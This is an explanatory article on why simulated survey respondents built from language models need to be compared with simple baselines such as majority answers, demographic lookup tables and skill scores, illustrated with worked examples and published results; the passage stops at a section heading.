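# Baselines for Testing Simulated Survey Respondents

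## Simulated respondents and the purpose of a baseline

A simulated respondent is a language model (a program that predicts how a text will continue) prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. Researchers and companies use simulated respondents to estimate public opinion, try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork, and guess how hard-to-recruit groups would react. They usually check the simulated answers by comparing them with real ones. Agreement between the two does not by itself show that the model has captured why people disagree with each other.

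Far simpler predictors also match real answers much of the time. For example, one might predict the majority view for everyone, while another predicts the usual answer among people of the same age and education. A baseline is a predictor of this kind. Comparing simulated respondents with a baseline shows how much of their agreement with real answers requires a language model.

### From a profile to an answer

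Three things go into the prompt: a profile of the person, a question, and the answer options. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) writes the task as a function, φ(q, A, D) ⇒ a, in which q is the question, A the set of options, D the demographic profile (sex, decade of birth, religion and so on) and a the option that comes out. A short prompt, close in form to the one that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, put to four models, might read:

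```
Answer as the following person would.
- Age: 62
- Sex: female
- Highest degree: high school
- Region: Midwest
- Political views: moderate

Statement: A doctor should be allowed to end the life of
an incurably ill patient who asks for it.
A. Agree
B. Disagree

Reply with one letter only.
```

The profile can also be a first-person backstory, with lines such as "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative". Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used this form in *Out of One, Many* because they worked with GPT-3, an early model that continued text and did not take instructions well. They ended each backstory with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "In 2016, I voted for".

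The simplest output is a letter, which a short program converts into an answer. Chen and colleagues count refusals and unreadable replies as invalid and report how often they occur. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes another method, for researchers who can see the model's internal probabilities. Before producing any output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The researcher keeps the probabilities for "A" and "B", discards the rest, and rescales the pair to sum to one. If "A" has 0.45 and "B" has 0.15, the rescaled answer distribution is 75 percent agree and 25 percent disagree. A researcher can also ask the model for a distribution directly, as Chen and colleagues do in their second prompt, where they request a probability for each option instead of a single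 answer.

Two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions if one counted single answers and the other asked for percentages. The standard procedure treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people with a given profile would give, and then counts the draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which this procedure fails. A model with further training to follow instructions returned option A in all 200 calls, but when asked once for the whole distribution, it gave the correct 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B.

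The layout of the options also affects the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that all of them were biased towards or against whichever option was labelled A. Those models are now old, but Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, still shuffle the options as a precaution wherever they have no natural order.

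### Silicon sampling

Few people are interested in the answers of a single simulated respondent. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" for building a sample of simulated respondents whose described traits copy those of a real sample. They wrote one backstory for each of thousands of participants in American surveys.

Their reason for copying real people was statistical. The people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model left to itself will reflect the wrong mix. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. Then

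P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. Silicon sampling takes P(B), the mix of people, from a proper survey. Only P(V | B), the way that people with a given backstory vote, comes from the model.

In an invented example, 1,000 survey respondents each agree or disagree with one statement. Of the 500 people in group A, 80 percent agree, and of the 500 in group B, 40 percent agree. So 400 people in group A and 200 in group B agree, which is 60 percent of the whole sample. In the formula, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. A silicon sample gets the group shares (both 0.5) right by construction, but the model has to produce the agreement rates (0.8 and 0.4), and nothing in the procedure guarantees that these will be correct.

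In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) loosened the method by having GPT-3.5 answer for invented people. They drew each person's race, gender, age, party and four other traits at random, each from that trait's distribution in the real sample. This requires no records of individuals, which helps researchers who have not yet run a survey. But because no simulated respondent has a real counterpart, the simulation is limited in what it can show.

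### Three claims that a study may make

"Agreement with human answers" can mean that the model predicts individuals' answers, reproduces the differences between groups, or reproduces the share of the population that gives each answer.

The individual claim is that the model, given a person's profile, returns that person's own answer. Testing it requires a real answer to compare with each simulated one, so the samples of Sun and colleagues cannot support it. The group claim is about the 80 and the 40 in the invented survey. A model can fail by exaggerating the gap as well as by missing it, so Chen and colleagues measure how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning accounts for, first among real people and then in the model's output. The population claim is only about the 60 percent, the question's marginal distribution. According to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish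 User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), evaluations of silicon samples often rely on this kind of aggregate agreement.

Evidence for one of these claims supports another in only one direction, from finer detail to coarser. In a real survey the group figures always add up to the population figure, because both come from the same people, so a model that has both groups right also has the population right. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) turns this into a test for models by prompting with coarse profiles, then with finer ones, and checking whether the finer answers add up to the coarse ones. But a model can have the population right and the groups wrong. If it reverses the groups in the invented survey, with group A agreeing at 40 percent and group B at 80, the total is still 60 percent. Similarly, a model with the correct 80 and 40 percent may still have picked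 the wrong hundred people in group A to disagree.

Guessing individuals' answers well also doesn't ensure accurate group shares. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. Someone who knows only a person's group and has to name one answer should guess "agree" for everyone in group A and "disagree" for everyone in group B, since those guesses are the most likely to be right. But they put agreement at 100% in group A and 0% in group B. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that matching the distribution better can, in turn, lower accuracy on single responses.

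Simulated respondents can match the real shares on every question and still differ from real people. Kumagae and Kaneko describe a generator that draws each answer independently from the real shares. Its answers to any single question are indistinguishable from the human sample's, but its respondents combine answers in ways that real people do not.

Authors sometimes test at more than one level in the same paper. Argyle and colleagues say they do not evaluate correspondence at the individual level in their study of closed-ended questions. But their study of presidential votes, which found close agreement, does compare the model's choice with each participant's reported vote. Readers therefore have to check which level of claim a given number supports.

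### The same answer for different reasons

None of the three claims is about why people answer as they do. For example, Anna and Ben might both answer yes when asked whether euthanasia is ever justifiable, Anna because she cannot accept that a dying patient should have to suffer, and Ben because he thinks competent adults have the right to decide how their lives end. A yes-or-no survey records the same answer for both.

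Real supporters divide in a similar way. In *New Zealand medical students’ views of euthanasia/assisted dying across different year levels*, one student supports euthanasia for a patient who is suffering and close to death, and adds that this may be one of the only situations in which to use it. Another argues that people deemed competent should be able to choose it. *Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians* reports the reasons given by 20 supporters of legalization: 11 cited the relief of symptoms as a last resort, 11 patient autonomy, and 14 the reassurance of knowing that there is a way to avoid suffering. They gave about two reasons each on average, so most people probably divide less neatly than Anna and Ben.

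Frequency matching means predicting answers from how often people in general, or people of a given kind, have given them. Reason modelling means predicting answers from a representation of a person's reasons for giving them, so that the predictions change when the reasons do.

Anna's and Ben's reasons lead to different answers about a patient who wants to die but is in no pain and could live for years. Ben's reason still applies, but Anna's concern with suffering does not. If the two have the same demographic profile and the same past yes-or-no answers, a predictor built from that information must predict the same answer for both. A predictor that represents Anna's concern with suffering can predict different answers.

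A frequency matcher is any method that bases its predictions only on counts of answers, however accurate those predictions are. It may use dozens of traits and thousands of past answers, and may do very well on questions like those it has data for. It could also handle the painless patient case if somebody had already surveyed people about it.

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that simulated people should revise their stances when key assumptions or circumstances change, which is close to reason modelling. It also warns that language models can produce fluent rationalizations after the fact. A model's answer can therefore include "because patients should not have to suffer" even if that consideration played no part in producing it.

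### Why this matters for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the last of these as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation reads

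M(y | x, g) ≈ H(y | x, g),

where M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, H is the share of people who give it, and g is the group that the model is meant to represent.

A random number generator could be set to print "agree" 80 percent of the time for profiles from group A and 40 percent of the time for profiles from group B. On the invented survey, it would exactly meet the definition of distributional pluralism, both for each group and for the whole population. It would do so using only those two percentages, so a system can satisfy the definition by matching a population's answer shares, without any account of people's reasons for their answers.

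The definition is reasonable for the uses Sorensen and colleagues propose, such as simulating populations and piloting surveys, where the shares may be all that anyone needs. They also acknowledge as limits that a distributionally pluralistic model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that somebody has to choose the population. Their definition of steerable pluralism comes closer to covering reasons, since it requires a response that "is consistent with, or follows from" the chosen perspective, but a response that is merely consistent would still pass.

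Matching a survey's answer shares does not show that a model could speak for the people behind them. If a legislature moves from patients in agony to patients in no pain, Anna and Ben will disagree, and the original percentage does not determine how many supporters will side with each. Anne Kerr, who chairs the assisted dying advisory board of Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, has said that policy makers want evidence that goes beyond "for" or "against". *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a more philosophical version of the complaint. It draws on an older sense of pluralism, which it traces to Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls. In this sense, disagreement has to stay visible within a conversation, and a model should change its position because of reasons, not pressure. That standard concerns how a model behaves in a conversation, so it cannot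 be applied to a set of answer shares.

Some evidence suggests that outputs alone can hide the difference. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models on organizational decisions and scores the process behind each decision separately from the decision. In one domain, models with very different process scores reached similar accuracy. These were not survey answers, so the result applies to simulated respondents only by analogy.

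### Null baselines

A null baseline is a predictor that does not represent any reasons for an answer. A model must beat it before the model's score counts as evidence that it does more than the baseline. This is roughly the role of a null hypothesis in statistics. If a table of past answers does as well as the model, the score is no evidence that the model captures anything beyond what is in the table.

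Many evaluations skip this step. Chen and colleagues point to two large benchmarks, WorldValuesBench and SocioBench, that compare models' answers with human answers but not with the predictions of any simpler method. Accuracy on such a benchmark does not show whether the simulation added information.

Four families of null baseline cover most of what a simulated respondent might be doing without reasons:

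- The majority answer predicts, for every person, whatever most people said.
- A demographic lookup table records the answer shares among people with the same combination of traits and predicts new people of that kind from them.
- Regression on demographics fits a weight to each trait, so that it can also predict for combinations of traits that are rare in the data.
- Collaborative filtering predicts a person's answer from their other answers and from the answers of people who responded similarly.

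Chen and colleagues include the first three but not collaborative filtering, which would have had little data to use because few people in their samples answered more than one of the questions. The invented survey has the same limitation because it contains only one statement. Collaborative filtering is the obvious baseline for a digital twin, a simulated respondent given extensive information about one real person, because it could also use any past answers included in the twin's prompt.

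## Accuracy, skill scores and the majority-answer baseline

The simplest null baselines use no information about the respondent. Most of them need other people's answers to the question, and one needs only the list of options.

### Predictors that ignore the respondent

In the invented survey, 600 of the 1,000 people agree with the statement, so the majority-answer predictor predicts "agree" for everyone. Its accuracy, the share of people whose exact answer it predicts, is 60 percent. People use the name "majority-answer" even when there are more than two options and the most common answer falls short of a majority.

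A uniform random guess gives every option the same chance, so it is right half the time on a two-option question and a tenth of the time on a ten-point scale.

When 60 percent of people agree and 40 percent disagree, a predictor that draws each answer at random from that marginal distribution is right 52 percent of the time on average. The prediction and the person's answer are both "agree" in 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both "disagree" in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). A thousand such draws would come close to the real 60–40 split, whereas the majority-answer predictor gives "agree" for everyone.

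*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* contains a short proof that no predictor without information about the respondent can beat the majority answer on accuracy. Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, and qᵢ the probability that the predictor outputs it. The expected accuracy is

U = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The q's sum to one, so U is a weighted average of the real shares and cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum when the predictor puts all its weight on the most common option. With two options, accuracy rises by 2p − 1 for each unit of probability moved to the majority answer. In the invented survey, 2p − 1 is 0.2, so raising the probability of "agree" from 60 to 100 percent adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and increases accuracy from 52 to 60 percent.

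On an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a baseline can also predict the median for everyone, which is the answer with half the people on either side. The median is a better constant prediction than the majority answer when a score gives credit for near misses.

Each of these predictors except the uniform guess must be computed from the answers of people other than the person being predicted. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) divided their participants into five parts and computed each person's baseline from the four parts that excluded that person. Including a person's own answer hardly changes the baseline when there are hundreds of respondents, but it can determine the baseline in a group of three.

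### Draws and best guesses

Suppose a simulator has learned the true agreement rates in the invented survey, 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, and draws its answers at random at those rates. It is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in group A and 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in group B. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent, the same as always predicting "agree", even though it reproduces the group differences exactly and the constant prediction ignores them.

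If the same simulator instead names each group's most common answer, it is right for 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, or 70 percent overall. The extra ten points come entirely from the decision rule, the step that turns a set of probabilities into one answer. The drawn answers and the majority baseline both score 60 percent, so a researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that group membership carries no information. The model and the baseline must use the same rule. The model then scores 60 percent against the baseline's 52 if both draw, or 70 against 60 if both give their best guess.

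Real data show the same effect. *Das Man* used a question on abortion law from the 2020 American National Election Studies and grouped respondents by sex, race, education and religion. Weighted by each group's share of the population, accuracy was 0.56 for naming each group's most common answer, 0.44 for drawing answers from each group's true shares, and 0.49 for GPT-4, scored by the probabilities it assigned to the options. GPT-4 was therefore more accurate than a perfect simulator that draws its answers, even though the paper's main criticism is that the model underrepresents minority opinions. On immigration policy, the three accuracies were 0.59, 0.45 and 0.55, in the same order.

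When every group counted equally, the best-guess figure for abortion rose to 0.77. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the paper took each group's most common answer from the same people it scored. It divided about 6,500 people into 395 groups, and in a group with one member, the most common answer is always that member's own.

A language model's decision rule depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model gives its most probable answer, and at one it draws an answer from its own probabilities. Chen and colleagues ran their models at temperature one and compared them with baselines that named the most common answer, which seems to put the models at a disadvantage. This probably mattered little for the Claude models, which nearly always gave the same answer when Chen and colleagues repeated a prompt. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet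 4.6 changed its answer 1.1 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it 2.6 percent of the time.

### Scoring the probabilities

A researcher can avoid choosing a decision rule by scoring the predicted probabilities directly. Two measures are common, and for both, lower is better.

Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over people. A predictor that gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the person agrees and 1.61 if the person disagrees. If it gives the actual answer zero probability, the loss is infinite. Predicting the majority answer with certainty therefore gives an infinite average loss if anyone answers differently, so the marginal distribution is used as the baseline instead.

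The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the chosen option counts as one and every other option as zero. For the same prediction of 0.8, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the person agrees and 1.28 if the person disagrees. The score cannot exceed 2, so a single confident mistake worsens the average less than under log-loss.

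Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a predictor gets its best score, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Rounding 80 percent up to 100 percent improves accuracy or leaves it unchanged, but it makes both scores worse. The simple predictors score as follows on the invented survey.

| Probabilities used | Accuracy when drawing | Accuracy of best guess | Log-loss | Brier score |
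|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (50–50) | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Marginal (60–40) | 52% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| True group shares | 60% | 70% | 0.587 | 0.40 |

Small differences in log-loss are easy to misread without a reference point. Chen and colleagues asked their models for a probability for each option on 16 questions from the World Values Survey, many of them with ten-point scales. Sonnet 4.6 had a log-loss of 1.88 and Llama 3.3 70B had 1.94. If every question counts equally, a uniform guess would score about 1.99, so Llama's probabilities were barely more informative than that. But even the demographic lookup table that Chen and colleagues fitted to real answers scored 1.85 on the same rows, so these answers are hard to predict from a profile.

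### Near misses on ordered scales

Exact-match accuracy treats a 6 as no better than a 1 when the real answer is 7. Distance-based accuracy gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale),

where the absolute error is the number of scale points between prediction and answer. On a yes-or-no question this equals ordinary accuracy. On longer scales it produces high numbers for very little.

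In an invented five-point question, 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of people choose options 1 to 5, respectively. Predicting 3 for everyone is exactly right for 40 percent of people, but the average miss is only 0.8 points on a scale with a range of 4, so the distance-based accuracy is 80 percent. Drawing from the marginal distribution gives 70 percent, and even picking each option with equal probability gives 64 percent. A simulated respondent that scores 75 percent on this question is therefore less accurate than predicting 3 for everyone.

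The best constant prediction is the most common answer for exact matches, the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a mismatch between forecast and score can make a well-informed forecaster look worse than a naive one. In its simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true expected value each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the statistician reported means, and absolute error is minimised by the median. An equally well-informed forecaster who reported medians had an absolute error of 0.86.

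Ahn and colleagues used such a constant, the other participants' average answer to the same question, to re-examine simulated respondents from four earlier studies. They scored the released answers from three of the studies and, for SocSci210, generated the answers themselves with the released model. Each row below uses its own definition of accuracy, so the model and the baseline can be compared only within a row. The skill score in the last column, defined below, is calculated from the two accuracies and is negative when the model does worse than the baseline.

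| Data and model | Model | Average answer | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy of digital twins, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | −0.05 |
| Twin-2K-500 survey, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | −0.12 |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | −0.06 |
| SocSci210 experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | −0.07 |

The average answer beat the models in all four comparisons. The margins are small, but the models in the first two rows had extensive records of each person that the baseline did not use. The first and third rows report absolute error, so by Gneiting's argument the median would have been at least as hard to beat as the average.

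In other recent comparisons, simple baselines also usually matched or beat the models. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested how well models predict people's privacy decisions across five studies. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a persona, averaged 40.4 percent, against 48.8 percent for the majority answer. The gap was small in the study on conversational agents (51.80 against 54.50 percent) and much wider in the one on chatbots (41.75 against 55.55 percent). The baseline had a slight unfair advantage because it was fitted on data that included the people it predicted. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores the average answers of demographic groups instead of individuals' answers. A baseline that gave every group the same average matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations of run and prompting mode.

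All of these comparisons are open to the objection that the majority answer is only available to someone who has already asked people the question. Ahn and colleagues note that one similar evaluation left out majority baselines for this reason, treating them as oracles, and they reply that in their own data the answers exist. That is a good reply if the claim is that the model has captured individuals, because such a model should beat the majority answer whether or not that answer was easy to get. It does not show whether the model is useful for a question nobody has asked yet.

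### Correlation across people

Predicting the same answer for everyone can give high accuracy, but it cannot distinguish between respondents. Correlation across people measures how well predictions do this. For one question, it shows whether respondents with higher predictions also gave higher answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. If every prediction is the same, the correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero.

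Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions have the right level or spread. In the invented survey, predicting the true shares (0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B) gives a correlation of 0.41 with the answers. Predicting 1 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.2, gives the same correlation. A model can therefore exaggerate the difference between groups, or put group A on the wrong side of 50 percent, without lowering its correlation. The decision rule matters here too, because drawing answers from the true shares lowers the correlation to 0.17.

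The calculation has to use one question at a time. If a researcher pools many questions, a predictor can get a high correlation merely by giving high predictions for questions that people tend to answer high. Ahn and colleagues computed such a correlation for each person in the megastudy, across the questions that person answered. The correlation averaged 0.35 for GPT-4.1's predictions and 0.415 for the average answer of everyone else, which contained no information about the person.

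To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted each question's human average from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between what was left. The results were low, at 4.4 percent for the megastudy, 5.3 percent for Twin-2K-500, 10.8 percent for the election data and 1.8 percent for SocSci210. When they paired each megastudy participant with the predictions made for somebody else in the same study, the figure fell to at most 0.036 percent. So GPT-4.1's predictions did capture some differences between individuals, which the average answer cannot do because it is the same for everyone.

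One reason the model loses on accuracy is that it gets the averages wrong. On the megastudy questions, GPT-4.1's average prediction was about 8.6 points away from the human average on a 100-point scale. A little correct information about individuals cannot make up for an error that large on every question.

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure over the answers, and none reported the average answer as a baseline.

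### Skill scores and completeness

A skill score puts the baseline into the number itself:

skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error).

A skill score of zero means the prediction was no better than the baseline, one means it was perfect, and a negative score means the baseline was better. In the invented survey, the majority answer has an error rate of 40 percent and the best guess for each group has an error rate of 30 percent, so the skill score is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25.

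Predictions based on the same knowledge of the groups have a skill of 0.17 on the Brier score and 0.13 on log-loss, both measured against the marginal distribution. Changing the baseline has a larger effect than changing the error measure. Against a coin toss, the best guess for each group has a skill of 0.40, and the majority answer has a skill of 0.20. A skill score therefore means little unless it is reported with both its error measure and its baseline.

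Perfect prediction is also out of reach for most survey questions, since people with the same profile disagree with each other. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, made the point with two other prediction problems. An accuracy of 55 percent would be a remarkable success for the direction of a stock price and a dismal failure for the movement of the Earth. They proposed a measure that they call completeness:

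completeness = (naive error − model error) ÷ (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as a uniform guess. The best achievable error is the error left when a predictor uses the available information as well as possible. Completeness is a model's reduction of the naive error as a share of the largest possible reduction.

The choice of naive rule matters as much for completeness as it does for skill. Suppose a model that sees only people's group is right about 65 percent of them in the invented survey, where no such model can exceed 70 percent. If the naive rule is the majority answer, the model's completeness is (0.40 − 0.35) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30), or 50 percent. If the naive rule is a coin toss, the model's completeness is 75 percent, and the majority answer's is 50 percent.

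Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a table that stores the best prediction for each combination of features. They built the table from one part of the data and scored it on the rest. One theory of how people value gambles was 95 percent complete, even though its raw error looked large. The best model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete. Better predictions about gambles would require new information about the person or the gamble, whereas predictions about random sequences could still improve a lot using the same information.

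With unlimited data, a demographic lookup table would be the best possible predictor of survey answers from a demographic profile. A language model simulating respondents from the profile alone could at most equal it. If a model beats a real lookup table, it does so because the table had too few people in some cells or because the two used different traits.

Completeness also depends on the data and on which features are available, as Fudenberg and colleagues warn. If a survey started to record why people like Anna and Ben support euthanasia, the best achievable error on questions about painless patients would fall. The completeness of a model that uses only demographics would then fall too, even though its predictions had not changed. A model can therefore have high completeness relative to demographics and still miss everything that depends on people's reasons.

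Two later papers qualify the measure further. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which is how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. A model flexible enough to fit any pattern will also fit the real one, so its good fit is little evidence for its theory. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes "fitted" completeness, which scores the best-fitting version of a theory, from "probabilistic" completeness, which accounts for all the versions the theory allows and the weight it gives each. A theory that allows many badly fitting versions does worse on probabilistic completeness.

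The choice of prompt can also change how a model compares with a baseline. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options raised Haiku 4.5's accuracy on their American questions from 0.587 to 0.606, while their demographic lookup table scored 0.589. Reporting only the better prompt can turn a near tie into a small win. It would be fairer to average accuracy over prompts that ought to be equivalent, or to fix the prompt before looking at the answers.

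### Dividing by the test-retest ceiling

People do not always repeat their own answers. If a survey asks the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, some of them will change their minds, misread the question or pick a neighbouring option. The share who give the same answer again is the test-retest ceiling. The argument for it is that nobody should expect a model to predict people better than they predict themselves, so researchers divide the model's accuracy by it:

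normalised accuracy = model accuracy ÷ test-retest accuracy.

Suppose that 75 percent of people in the invented survey repeat their answer when asked again. Dividing by this rate turns a model's 63 percent accuracy into a normalised accuracy of 84 percent, but it also turns the majority answer's 60 percent into 80 percent. The 84 percent therefore doesn't show that the model has captured most of what there is to know about the respondents. Normalising raises every predictor's score, and the only informative part is still the gap between model and baseline.

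Ahn and colleagues recalculated results from the Twin-2K-500 survey, in which participants' earlier answers matched their later ones with a distance-based accuracy of 81.63 percent. GPT-4.1-mini scored 72.65 percent, which is 89.0 percent of that figure, while predicting the average answer scored 75.56 percent, which is 92.6 percent of it. Park and colleagues' often-cited result, that interview-based agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did, is the same type of ratio and also needs to be compared with the score for the average answer.

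A less misleading version of the score sets the floor at the accuracy of the constant-answer baseline instead of at zero, and the top at the retest accuracy, as completeness does. With the same accuracies as before, the 63 percent model would score (63 − 60) ÷ (75 − 60), or 20 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini would score (72.65 − 75.56) ÷ (81.63 − 75.56), or about −48 percent.

Test-retest accuracy is also not strictly a ceiling, because a good predictor can exceed it. Someone who would say "agree" on 80 percent of occasions repeats her own answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always predicts "agree" is right about her 80 percent of the time. Her earlier answer is a less accurate predictor because it is itself a random draw, and is sometimes her less likely answer. A normalised score above 100 percent would therefore not be a mistake.

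Correlations allow a stricter limit. After removing each question's average, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 between the two sets of answers in Twin-2K-500, which were collected a median of about four weeks apart. Under their statistical model, this means that 61.2 percent of the variation between people on a question is stable and the rest is noise. A perfect predictor of each person's stable tendencies would therefore reach a squared correlation of 61.2 percent. The person's own earlier answer, which is also noisy, would reach only about 37 percent (0.612 squared). GPT-4.1-mini reached 5.3 percent, well below both figures, so noise in people's answers was not what limited its performance.

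The same researchers think two earlier studies of these digital twins disagreed because they used different scores. One divided the twins' accuracy by retest accuracy and concluded that the twins performed well. The other correlated predictions with answers across people for each question and found that the predictions distinguished poorly between participants.

### Personality twins that are right on average

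*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) the Facebook posts of 125 users. Each model rated 60 statements as if it were the user, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", with the statements either all in one prompt or one per prompt. The researchers averaged the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared them with the users' real scores.

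The population baselines came from an internet sample of more than 130,000 people. The main one drew a random score from that sample's distribution, and another gave everyone the sample's average. Another baseline gave everyone the midpoint, 3. For the model-internal baseline, the same language model answered the questionnaire without any posts, which shows its default answers.

On openness, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average and Gemma by 0.49, compared with 0.68 for the random draw. But the random draw is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve and the test group resembles the population, its average error is about 1.4 times that of guessing the mean every time. Guessing a well-chosen constant would give an average error of roughly 0.8 times the standard deviation of the users' real scores, which the paper reports. The table compares that estimate with some of the reported errors.

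| Trait | Random draw | Constant (estimate) | Model with posts | Model without posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.68 | about 0.5 | GPT-4 0.50, Gemma 0.49 | Gemma 0.47, Llama 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | about 0.5 | GPT-4 0.60, Llama 0.68 | Mistral 0.54, Gemma 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | about 0.6 | Gemma 0.65 | Gemma 0.63 |

None of these models clearly beats the constant, and several do as well without seeing any of the person's posts. The posts helped in some cases. With them, Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, and Mistral's on extraversion fell from 1.32 to 0.88. But without the posts, both models had done much worse than a constant on those traits, so the posts may have done little more than move their predictions towards ordinary scores.

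Di Cursi and colleagues then split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness averaged 0.50, but it was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. For the least open users, GPT-4 did worse than the random draw. The median user in this sample had an openness of 4.25, so predicting roughly 4.6 for everyone would produce much the same pattern. The average error of 0.50 therefore can't on its own rule out that GPT-4 ignored the users' posts, although its error without them was somewhat higher, at 0.58.

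Low average error can hide this sort of failure because most people are near the middle or peak of any such distribution. A predictor that always predicts a value there makes many small errors and a few large ones, and the large ones all fall on the people who differ most from everyone else. A digital twin would have been worth having for these people, since the average already describes the others fairly well.

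In a separate test, the researchers left out the posts and put the person's real trait scores into the prompt. GPT-4 then beat the baselines for low, middle and high scorers on extraversion and neuroticism. So it could fill in the questionnaire as an unusual person, at least for some traits, when the prompt stated how that person was unusual. The smaller models mostly could not. Longer extracts from a user's posts did not reliably reduce any model's error.

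Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, reasoning that they can look low when scores cluster and absolute errors are small. Ahn and colleagues would instead treat a low correlation alongside a small error as a warning sign. Splitting the error by quartile catches much of the same problem, but with 125 users, each outer quartile contains only about 31 people, whereas a correlation would have used all 125. The four models are also old now, and Di Cursi and colleagues say that newer proprietary models may do better, especially with long texts and explicit profiles.

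## Demographic lookup tables

A demographic lookup table predicts a person's answer from the answers of other people with the same traits. In a silicon sample, a language model also predicts answers from profiles. The table is therefore the most direct baseline for a model that is given only a demographic profile.

### Building the table

The table requires existing survey answers to the question. The researcher randomly splits the respondents into a fit half, for building the table, and a held-out half, for scoring it, so that she never scores the table on answers that went into it. She then sorts the people in the fit half into demographic cells, one for each combination of traits, and calculates the share of people in each cell who chose each answer.

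The invented survey has only two cells, group A and group B. If both halves have the same agreement rates as the full sample, the fit half produces this table:

| Cell | People | Agree | Disagree | Most common answer | Probability of "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 | 200 | 50 | Agree | 0.80 |
| Group B | 250 | 100 | 150 | Disagree | 0.40 |

To predict a held-out person's answer, the researcher looks up the person's cell and uses either its most common answer or its full set of answer shares. In this example, the most common answer is right 70 percent of the time, and the shares have a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the marginal distribution. A common variant of the Brier score for two-option questions counts the error on only one option, which halves the scores to 0.20 and 0.24 but leaves the skill at about 17 percent.

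### Sparse cells, back-off and smoothing

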